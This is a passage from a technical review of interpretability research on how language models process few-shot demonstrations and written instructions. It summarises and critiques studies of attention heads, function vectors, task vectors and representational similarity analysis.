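Gao and Gao traced this to a signal they call the gate. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect when a label has occurred before. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this information at the final arrow, where it takes the form of one direction in the residual stream. The gate affects how the readers divide their attention. A head's attention has to add up to 100%, so when the readers have nothing to copy, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, a position researchers call an attention sink.

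The share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + (N-n) + r + e^{z}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt and $n$ the number that match. The score of a matching label is $s$, the score of the sink is $z$, and non-matching labels have a score of 0. The term $r$ covers all other tokens.

The prompt about the suitcase has two matching labels out of four. Suppose that $s = 2$ and $r = 0$. If the sink has a score of 4, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers the sink's score to 1, they get 76%, although the match itself is no better. In three of Qwen's strongest readers, the gate lowered the sink's score relative to that of a matching label by 1.75 to 3.65.

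After Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head, the formula predicted attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen on prompts with twelve examples. It failed on prompts with eighteen. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which it spreads over more labels as examples are added.

One reader in Qwen put 21% of its attention on the first token when labels recurred and 91% when all four labels were different. With the repeat detectors disabled, Gao and Gao turned the lookup on artificially by adding the gate direction to prompts with four different labels, which raised the margin by 0.58 nats. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect ran through the readers' search vectors, and they could not trace the rest. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still answered with a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for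 Qwen.

The gate may exist because most text contains no list of examples, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. To test this, Gao and Gao trained very small transformers from scratch. The models developed a gate only when the training data included prompts whose labels did not repeat and did not help predict the answer.

The readers pay more attention to later examples, which biases the model towards the last label in the prompt. Another group of about two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteracts this bias by pushing the output away from that label. Removing the brakes nearly tripled the average margin, but it also made the model tend to repeat whichever label came last.

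### How far the lookup extends

Gao and Gao checked whether the heads they had identified were enough by replacing the output of every other head at the final arrow. Under the stricter version of this test, a set of 79 heads, with the late MLP layers intact, kept roughly half to three-fifths of the margin. Further searches produced a set of 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, which did better than the full model because many of the excluded heads had been reducing its performance. The test didn't interfere with the label tokens, so it supports the account of how the model reads the stored labels and classes, but the account of how it stores them depends on the patching experiments.

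The lookup can only use classes that the model already represents. Qwen never learned from examples to sort words by their third letter or by whether their length was even. When Gao and Gao wrote suitable keys into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%.

Gao and Gao also tried labels with a meaning, such as "animal" and "food". About half of the margin then followed the examples, and half followed the meanings of the words. Most of the half that followed meanings came from outside the circuit. Zero-shot prompts may also use this part, but Gao and Gao didn't test that. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all had the same kinds of heads, but the part that follows the examples grew faster with size than the part that follows meanings. Wei and colleagues reported that large models follow flipped labels more readily, and this result suggests that they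 do so because the balance between existing parts changes.

The circuit covers short sentences, two classes and up to twelve examples. Gao and Gao explicitly leave out instructions.

Their readers select examples that match the query, while Bakalova and colleagues found no such preference. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In the capitals task, every example is evidence for the same relation and the answer comes from the weights, whereas in the "foo" and "bar" task only examples of the right class contain the answer. The models and prompt formats also differed, so a direct test would need both kinds of task in one model. In any case, the phrase "the few-shot mechanism" is too broad, because what the model retrieves from its examples depends on the task.

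In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) patched late MLP outputs to study how a model recognises the kind of task, and the whole residual stream to study how it remembers specific pairs. Kim claims to have separated the two processes, but the residual stream includes those MLP outputs and Kim scored the two patches by different measures, so the experiment doesn't show two separate mechanisms.

### Where an instruction is assembled

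An instruction has no example answers where the model could collect information. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked instead at the last token of the instruction, which in their prompts was always a full stop or a colon. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, both the base versions and versions further trained on instructions and human preferences.

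A typical prompt was "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective. The researchers saved the residual-stream activations at the full stop, then ran the adjective without the instruction, preceded only by a filler token. Copying the saved activations onto the filler token moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The activations at the full stop therefore contained usable information about the whole request.

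Copying the activations from two layers at once helped more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer alone. In a task that asked whether an animal can fly, copying from layers 3 and 7 together worked well, and much better than copying from either one alone. Most circuit searches test one component at a time, so they could underestimate what an instruction contributes.

The instruction came before the adjective in the prompt, so the model must have formed this summary before reading the adjective. The experiment shows only that the last token carries enough information to help. The model may normally use other words in the instruction as well.

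To see how information reaches the answer, Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed the strongest attention links from token to token in the 1-billion-parameter models. They counted the paths that would put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths usually began at the end of the instruction than anywhere else. For the instruction about flying, which had a second sentence specifying a "yes" or "no" answer, most paths began at the full stop after the first sentence. The model seems to gather the information in a request at the point where the request is complete.

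The heads on these paths were similar across tasks in the earliest layers and differed more in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the summary of the instruction determines which later circuit handles the query. This evidence is weaker than the patching evidence because they observed the paths without intervening on them. Their similarity scores also compare two settings of the tracing method, so they compared tasks using plots of head activity.

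### When the instruction is no longer needed

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) provide causal evidence about timing in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* Their prompts gave the model a short record, such as a glyph called "sigma" and a fruit called "orange", and asked for one of the two fields. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they went one layer at a time, replacing the residual stream at the word "glyph" with its value from a prompt that asked for the fruit.

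The replacement often changed the answer to "orange" in early layers, but almost never did beyond a certain layer. Patching the last token of the prompt in the 8-billion-parameter model had almost no effect before that layer and a growing effect afterwards, though never as much as patching the keyword in early layers. Information about the request evidently leaves the keyword partway through the network, and some of it arrives at the last position.

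Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the transition as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts to carry it out. Their results fit equally well with the weaker claim that, by this layer, other positions have copied the relevant information from the keyword. Those positions might not use the information until several layers later. The transition came at about the same depth when the model had to perform two operations in a row, which supports the weaker claim.

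The instructions in these prompts also differ in what they change. Switching from "glyph" to "fruit" changes which item the model should look up, much as replacing Egypt with Japan would. Another task switches between the first and last letter of a word, which is closer to a change of task, and it showed the same pattern. None of the tasks required knowledge from outside the prompt, so the experiment can't show how an instruction triggers the recall of a capital.

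### The missing positions

In the traces of few-shot prompts, the model stores information at the answers or labels of its examples and later fetches it from there. A zero-shot prompt doesn't have these tokens, so we know without an experiment that these steps can't take place. For example, "The capital city of Egypt is" has no "Santiago" at which the model could connect Chile with its capital, and no earlier answers for the last position to attend to. Wessel makes the same point about the word-pattern task, where the earliest heads in the circuit write to positions that don't exist in a zero-shot prompt, although the later stages still work when they receive suitable input.

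The model uses these steps to work out the task from examples, so task identification must differ at least partly between the two styles. When the prompt gives an instruction instead, information about the task has to come from something other than examples, and the end of the instruction is one place where it collects.

Although a zero-shot prompt lacks the example positions, every head is still there and attends to something. When all the labels in Gao and Gao's prompts were different, the reader heads fell back on the first token, and they might do the same when there are no labels at all. But a head that picks up the task from "Santiago" and "Paris" could also do the same job by reading the word "capital", or a full stop that summarises the instruction.

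A ten-shot prompt also has many positions that a three-shot prompt lacks, yet Bakalova and colleagues could describe both with the same pattern of routes. Few-shot and zero-shot circuits differ by definition if their nodes are positions, but if the nodes are heads and MLP layers, finding out whether the circuits differ requires comparing them.

Task execution could still be the same, since both styles of prompt contain "Egypt", a last position, and a route between them. Bakalova and colleagues ran only few-shot prompts and did not interpret the MLP layers, so their results don't show whether the same components retrieve "Cairo" in both.

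When labels are arbitrary, identifying the task is harder to separate from executing it, because the label tokens in the examples supply the answer. But an instruction that states the mapping also puts both labels in the prompt, where the same model components could in principle read them.

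## Function vectors from examples and from instructions

Studies have traced few-shot prompts and instructions with different methods, so their results can't show whether the two styles engage the same attention heads. Davidson and colleagues used one procedure for both. They adapted it from Todd and colleagues, who had designed it to find the heads that carry information about the task to the last position of a few-shot prompt.

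### Extracting the vector

The procedure compares correct few-shot prompts with prompts with shuffled answers, such as "Chile: Paris; France: Santiago; Egypt:". Todd and colleagues carried it out in four steps, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

1. They ran the model on correct prompts for a task $t$, kept the prompts $P_t$ that it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token:

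$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

2. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the output of one head with this average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. The increase is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

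3. They averaged this effect over shuffled prompts and over tasks, and kept the heads with the highest averages. Call this set $\mathcal{A}$.
4. For each task, they summed the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $p$. If a shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 20%, and replacing one head's output raises it to 23%, that head scores 0.03 on that prompt. (These numbers are invented.)

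The third step averages over tasks, so the vectors for capitals, antonyms and translation all come from the same heads, and only the heads' outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

To test a vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This raised accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead raised its accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters a great deal.

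The same vectors worked better on shuffled prompts, where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. A shuffled prompt still shows the layout and the kind of answer, since "Paris" and "Santiago" are both capitals. The vector apparently doesn't supply all of this information when the prompt is only a query.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with Amsterdam when the capitals vector was added. Todd and colleagues infer that the model uses a similar task representation in ordinary text. The experiment shows only that the later layers respond to the vector in such text, not that the model would produce the vector without examples.

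### What the vector contains

The capitals vector, translated into vocabulary, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Todd and colleagues tested whether such vectors work only by making likely answers more probable. They built new vectors that matched only the 100 most probable words in each original vector's translation. On bare queries, the new capitals vector reached 58.1%, against 83.2% for the original, and the new antonym vector reached 4.8%, against 48.2%. A list of likely answers therefore accounts for much of the capitals vector's effect but very little of the antonym vector's.

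Some vectors also combine by addition. Given a list of countries, GPT-J can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country, subtracted the one for copying the first and added the one for copying the last. With the resulting vector, the model named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ordinary ten-shot prompting. Choosing an item and transforming it seem to be partly separate here. The same arithmetic failed for French translation, with an accuracy of 6%.

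The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues are similar to function vectors. A task vector is the whole residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, and it replaces the activation in the new run instead of being added to it. Hendel and colleagues also inserted task vectors into prompts that demonstrated a different task. Given examples of turning verbs into the past tense, one model did this correctly 96% of the time. After a task vector for "-ing" forms was inserted, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even with the past-tense examples still in the prompt. In the other two pairs of tasks, the output matched the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time.

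*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors capture similar information, and that both tend to work only when taken from the colon that precedes an answer. A function vector comes from a list of attention heads, which researchers can compare between prompts, while a task vector doesn't show which components produced it.

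### Function vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern the way it continued earlier in the prompt, had been the leading explanation of few-shot prompting. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head both as an induction head and as a function vector head, then took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

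Function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction scores, and induction heads rank similarly high on function vector scores. Removing the top induction heads could therefore lower few-shot accuracy because some of them also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

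This test somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. However, they measured accuracy on tasks they had not used for selection.

Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion partly because it used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens in a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affects this measure more than removing function vector heads. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

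In the Pythia models, which were saved at different stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

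These experiments covered only few-shot prompts. If models perform few-shot tasks mainly through function vector heads, the next question is whether they also use those heads to follow instructions.

### Extending the method to instructions

Davidson and colleagues ran the procedure on demonstrations and on instructions in 12 models, with 50 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used. The models were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four versions of OLMo-2 with 7 billion. After seeing examples of each task, Llama-3.1-405B wrote about 200 short instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and about 200 with no length limit. Nearly all the short instructions had 16 tokens or fewer. Davidson and colleagues kept the five instructions that worked best for each model and task.

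Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did well with both prompt styles, averaging 84.6% with ten demonstrations and 85.1% with the chosen instructions. Any difference between the heads is therefore unlikely to come from the model being able to do the tasks in only one style.

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues needed another kind of corrupted prompt. They used three, each similar to the real instruction in length and in how probable the model finds it. The examples below replace "Create an opposing term", an instruction for the antonym task:

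| Replacement for the instruction | Example | What the real instruction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "cabbage(path_info ===" | That there is a task, and which one |
| A piece of Wikipedia text | "Based in Toledo ," | That there is a task, and which one |
| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" | Which task it is |

They averaged each head's score over the three replacements and both instruction lengths, and took the top twenty heads for each style of prompt.

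Instructions yielded working function vectors, which in the best models raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50%. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, who had expected the signal from differently worded instructions to be too diffuse for a few attention heads to capture. But the instruction vectors did poorly on shuffled ten-shot prompts. Demonstration vectors also worked less well on bare queries than on the shuffled prompts used to select their heads.

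### The heads in common

Most of the top attention heads for demonstrations and for instructions differed. The two sets of 20 shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the numbers were the same for the instruction-tuned versions. These models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, and the overlap is probably not due to chance.

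Even the shared heads produced somewhat different outputs for instructions and demonstrations. Their average outputs for short and long instructions were more similar to each other than to their outputs for demonstrations. The outputs for instructions and demonstrations were more similar in later layers, so the signals may converge as they move through the model.

On average, the top twenty heads for demonstrations also had about two to five times the causal effect of the top twenty for instructions, depending on the model. The gap was smaller among the top hundred heads, and in all four OLMo-2 models the median head in the top hundred had a larger effect for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model uses more heads to infer the task from an instruction, and that each head contributes less.

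Some of this difference may come from how the method scores heads. It measures the increase in the answer's probability, which depends on the starting probability. Suppose a head multiplies the odds of "Cairo" by 2.7. That raises a probability of 20% to about 40%, but a probability of 2% to only about 5%. If uninformative instructions leave the right answer less likely than shuffled demonstrations do, heads of equal strength will get lower scores for instructions. But this wouldn't explain why the effects are more spread out.

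### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one. Adding both usually did help more, with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as the main exception. In that model, a third of the way through the layers was a poor place to add the instruction vector.

Adding two vectors also makes the intervention larger, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger push in much the same direction. Doubling one vector worked less well than adding both when they tested vectors in the setting the vectors didn't come from, or added them at the best layer for each model. The two vectors probably do carry some different information, but the experiment can't show how much.

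### Swapping the heads and their outputs

Davidson and colleagues also built two hybrid vectors. For one, they selected heads with instructions and summed those heads' average outputs on demonstrations. For the other, they selected heads with demonstrations and summed those heads' average outputs on instructions.

Both hybrids worked less well than the original vectors. The one with instruction heads and demonstration outputs usually lost less accuracy, except on shuffled prompts in the base models. Control vectors built from the least influential heads had no effect. Davidson and colleagues infer that models process instructions with heads that play a minor role in few-shot prompting, and that the main few-shot heads are less useful for instructions. They take this as evidence that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

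However, the hybrids differ in their outputs as well as their heads. Demonstrations might produce a clearer signal in any head that carries information about the task, in which case the hybrid with demonstration outputs would do better even if its heads were no more versatile than the other hybrid's.

Davidson and colleagues also support the asymmetry by measuring the causal effect of each set of heads on the other style. The table gives the average effect per head in percentage points. The brackets show this as a share of the effect that the affected style's own top twenty heads have, calculated from the paper's numbers.

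| Model | Instruction heads, tested on demonstrations | Demonstration heads, tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.29 (21%) | 0.18 (50%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.41 (16%) | 0.27 (37%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 (23%) | 0.10 (33%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.37 (25%) | 0.19 (28%) |

In absolute terms, instruction heads have a larger effect on demonstrations than demonstration heads have on instructions. In relative terms, the reverse is true in all four models. Davidson and colleagues argue that the absolute difference isn't just a matter of scale, because the median head in the whole model has a larger effect on instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either setting, so it is a poor basis for judging the scale of the strongest heads' effects. The scores don't clearly show that one set of heads is more general than the other.

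These averages also include the heads that belong to both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, if the four shared heads had the average score of a top demonstration head, they would account for nearly nine tenths of the instruction heads' effect on demonstrations, and the other sixteen might contribute very little. Scoring the shared and unshared heads separately would show whether this is the case.

### What post-training changes

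Instruction vectors worked much better in models with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. OLMo-2's developers released the base model and a version from each post-training stage, so the stages can be compared. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good responses, and it made the instruction vectors more effective. So did the second, preference training, which teaches the model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions.

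Post-training didn't increase the number of shared heads in the Llama models. In the base models, the heads selected only with instructions were several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads, but in the post-trained models they were at almost the same depth.

Adding vectors from the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2 to their base versions raised accuracy on bare queries nearly to the level that the same vectors achieved in the post-trained versions. Accuracy barely rose in the two Llama-3.2 base models. At least some base models can therefore respond to a signal that they don't produce effectively themselves.

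Davidson and colleagues' accuracy figures show that the base models could already follow many of the instructions, although the paper suggests that post-training creates another way to infer the task. With the five best instructions, the base version of OLMo-2 averaged 82.4%, compared with 83.6% for the final version. Using only the best instructions raises both averages, but the base model was evidently doing the tasks even though its instruction vectors were weak. The procedure must therefore miss much of what the base model does with an instruction. It replaces one head's output at a time, and only at the last token, so it would overlook information that many heads carry jointly or that the model uses at earlier positions.

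### From different heads to different mechanisms

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two styles of prompt engage partly overlapping mechanisms. Their results do show partly overlapping lists of heads, but it is less certain that the mechanisms differ to the same extent, mainly because of the choice of corrupted prompts.

Suppose an attention head carries only the information that the answer should be a city. In a few-shot prompt about capitals, shuffling the answers preserves this information because they are all still cities. Restoring the head's output then makes little difference, so the head gets a low score. Replacing an instruction with Wikipedia text removes the information, so restoring the head's output helps and the head gets a high score. The method would therefore list the head only under instructions, even if the model used it the same way for both prompts.

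The top heads were broadly similar across the three replacements, but those selected against instructions for other tasks differed somewhat from those selected against random tokens or Wikipedia text. Davidson and colleagues suggest that random tokens and Wikipedia text help to find heads that respond to the presence of any task. Shuffled demonstrations still look like a task, so they are less useful for finding such heads.

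A fairer comparison would corrupt both prompt styles in the same way, for example by replacing capitals with another relation in both the demonstrations and the instruction. Another option is to avoid corrupted prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from the output expected on general text, which takes only one run per prompt. Using this method for both styles would remove one source of artificial differences, but a large departure doesn't prove that a head affects the answer.

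The limit of twenty heads can also hide overlap, especially for instructions. When many heads have modest effects, small differences in score decide which ones make the list.

The measured overlap between two sets of top-ranked heads can depend heavily on the cut-off. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked heads by causal effect and by how consistently they represent a relation across formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rankings shared only 1 of their top 20 heads but 28 of their top 100, when chance would give about 10. The study compared rankings rather than prompt styles, but the cut-off could also affect the overlap between the top heads for demonstrations and those for instructions.

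Function vectors from one kind of few-shot prompt don't fully represent the task. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to vectors from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. Differences between function vectors from demonstrations and from instructions could therefore be partly due to the format of the prompt.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) provides independent evidence for separate mechanisms. Nam, Conklin and colleagues gave each head an adjustable gate that scales its output, and trained the gates to make the model predict the correct text as well as possible. They did this twice, once with slight pressure to keep the gates open and once with slight pressure to close them. A head counts as helpful if its gate stays open even under the pressure to close. Using a version of the method that contrasts two abilities, they found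 separable sets of heads for following instructions and for learning from examples, and could suppress one ability without disrupting the other. This is a stronger test than adding a vector because it shows that the model needs certain heads for one style of prompting but not for the other.

Yet the same experiments show why a difference in heads can be misleading. Nam and colleagues repeated the gating ten times on the same task with different random seeds. For questions about syntax in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 73% of the heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but fewer than 1% did so in all ten. Several groups of heads in the model were each sufficient for the task. Demonstrations and instructions could therefore lead the model to use different heads that do the same job.

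Function vectors also provide little evidence about task execution, which happens in later layers. Vectors from examples and from instructions can both trigger execution from the same bare query, so the later layers can evidently act on either, but they might use the same components or different ones. The list of function vector heads is incomplete even for task identification, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the heads whose outputs name the task are not among the top twenty function vector heads.

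Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that their method didn't find a common task representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists. They didn't work out which circuits the heads belong to. The tasks are simple, the models are small by current standards, and the experiments left out some classification tasks because the instructions didn't specify the answer format. They used one prompt template and ran each condition with a single random seed. They also added the vectors at a fixed depth in their main tests, which was clearly a bad choice for one model.

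Evidence from task vectors points towards more sharing between examples and instructions. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied models that accept both images and text. They took task vectors from written examples and from written instructions, and inserted them into runs that contained only an image. Either vector could make the model perform the task, and the average of the two needed fewer examples to work well.

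This is consistent with the finding about heads, because a task vector is a running total of the outputs of earlier layers. Two different sets of heads can therefore produce similar task vectors, and later layers would then receive nearly the same task signal from both prompts.

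## Searches for task representations shared across prompt styles

Davidson and colleagues ranked attention heads by causal effect and found that the top heads for demonstrations were mostly different from those for instructions. Researchers who chose heads or vectors by what they represent have found much more in common between the two kinds of prompt.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output describes the task in words. They read each head's output with the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network, converts it into vocabulary scores the way the model normally does after its final layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

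They collected the heads in five steps:

1. They wrote a list of words that describe each task. The list for antonyms includes "opposite" and "reverse", and the list for capitals includes "city" and "capital".
2. They ran the model on many prompts of one style, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and translated each head's output at the last token.
3. A head passed on a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on the list.
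4. A head that passed on at least 10% of the prompts became a lexical task head for that prompt style.
5. They did this separately for few-shot prompts and for instruction prompts, and compared the two sets of heads.

The study covers 17 tasks and 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tasks include translation, antonyms, past tenses and facts about countries, products and people. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for the main results, the two prompt styles share 73% of a task's lexical task heads on average. Different factual tasks also share many of these heads, while translation tends to use other heads.

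One matching word in ten, on one prompt in ten, is a lenient standard, and fewer heads meet stricter ones. The word lists also depend on the researchers' judgement, so Yang and colleagues also tried lists written by three other language models and found comparable heads.

A head could pass the test on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" by copying the word "city". A few-shot prompt has no such word to copy, but one about capitals contains many city names, so a head that translates to "cities" may only reflect the kind of answer the examples show.

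The antonym task provides more convincing evidence. After "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:", one head in layer 13 translates to "reverse" and "opposite", as it does after "The antonym of push is". Both words describe the relation between the words in each pair, not individual answers such as "wide" or "grant", so the model must have worked out that relation from the examples.

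### Inserting the task into bare queries

Two heads could produce similar words and still affect the rest of the model differently. To test this, Yang and colleagues averaged the output of the lexical task heads over many prompts, so that the average couldn't contain the answer for any one country. They then scaled up these averages and inserted them into bare queries, such as "Japan:", that the model had got wrong.

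Yang and colleagues changed only the source of the averages, keeping the heads and queries the same. Averages from few-shot prompts and from several wordings of the instruction raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, they took averages from a related task, using prompts like "The currency used in Japan is". These had less effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. The heads' contribution therefore seems to differ between tasks but stay much the same across the two prompt styles.

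The control rules out a general signal that only causes later layers to answer a question about Japan. It is less clear that the signal represents "capital", because a signal that represented only "a city" would also help with capitals and would be absent from a currency prompt. A stricter control would use another relation whose answers are cities, such as a country's largest port.

The intervention recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical task heads are only part of how the model represents a task, and that their importance varies. Because the intervention adds the heads' output to a run that lacked it, it shows that the heads can help produce the answer, but not that an ordinary few-shot or instruction run would fail without them.

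The effect also depends on the scaling factor. In a separate experiment on programming problems, Yang and colleagues amplified the heads that translate to "Python" while the model was writing JavaScript. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. At a higher strength, it only repeated the word "Python". These heads can evidently put the task's name directly into the answer, as well as influence how later layers work. On chained questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a park is, amplifying the heads for both steps recovered 12–50% of performance.

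Base models also have lexical task heads, though fewer than instruction-tuned models on most tasks. The heads are in largely the same places and have comparable effects. Davidson and colleagues found that base models had weak instruction vectors even though they could follow many instructions. Lexical task heads may be part of what their method missed in these models.

### From the task to the answer

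Yang and colleagues used the same thresholds to identify a second group, the retrieval heads, but required the matching word to be the correct answer, such as "Tokyo". They hypothesize that lexical task heads signal which fact about Japan is needed, and that retrieval heads then extract it.

Amplifying the lexical task heads on prompts that the model had failed made more retrieval heads produce the right answer, and individual retrieval heads added more to that answer's logit. So the signal about the task affects the heads that supply the answer.

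The two prompt styles also share retrieval heads, which is the study's most direct evidence about task execution. But a head can output "Tokyo" either because it looked up the capital or because it copied an answer that an earlier MLP layer had already computed. If it copied the answer, the model could use the same head in both styles but different components to compute it.

### Weak signals and competing tasks

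Accuracy can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. When asked for antonyms of the same words, Llama-3.1-8B scored up to four times as high with some prompts as with others. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the strength of the lexical task heads. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' output vectors were longer.

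Adding demonstrations had a similar effect, increasing both the number of active lexical task heads and the length of their output vectors. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these measures correlated positively with accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself because accuracy also rises with the number of shots, so it would correlate with anything that grows as the prompt gets longer.

Yang and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model. They took the heads' average output from successful prompts, amplified it, and inserted it while the model processed prompts that had failed. This corrected some of the failures, more on some tasks than on others.

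Other failures came from examples that fit two tasks. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the maker, so the correct answer is Dodge, but the model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and "North Korea" could be either its maker or its country. With such examples, the heads for companies were less active than with unambiguous ones, and the heads for countries were more active.

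The same thing happened when the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It was right 94% of the time when the examples allowed only that rule, but 0% of the time when the even number also came first in every example. The 0% somewhat overstates the failure, since "pick the first number" fits those examples equally well. The heads for the even-number rule are also less clear-cut than the others, because they translate to words like "pair" and "two".

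This kind of ambiguity can distort a comparison between prompt styles. An instruction to name the maker is unlikely to be read another way, while a few-shot prompt may partly activate another task. A researcher would then find different heads active only because the two prompts specified somewhat different tasks.

### One relation in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues looked for attention heads that represent a relation similarly in every prompt format, rather than translating heads into words. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses, and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5.

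All three formats are few-shot, with five demonstrations in the open-ended prompts and three in the multiple-choice prompts. The study can therefore show the effect of changing the format when examples are present, but it doesn't compare prompts with and without examples.

To select the heads, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For one head, let $v_i$ be its output on prompt $i$. The similarity of its outputs on two prompts is the cosine of the angle between them:

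$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two outputs point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal. A second matrix $D$ records which prompts illustrate the same relation, so $D_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ do and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two, taken over all pairs of different prompts:

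$$\text{score} = \rho\left(\{S_{ij}\}_{i>j},\ \{D_{ij}\}_{i>j}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. A head scores high if its outputs are most similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. The table shows two invented heads on four prompts:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation ($D$) | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
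|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended; antonym, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plural, open-ended; plural, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Antonym, open-ended; plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice; plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Antonym, open-ended; plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice; plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

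Head A groups the prompts by relation and scores 0.83, the maximum possible given the many ties in $D$. Head B groups them by format and scores −0.41.

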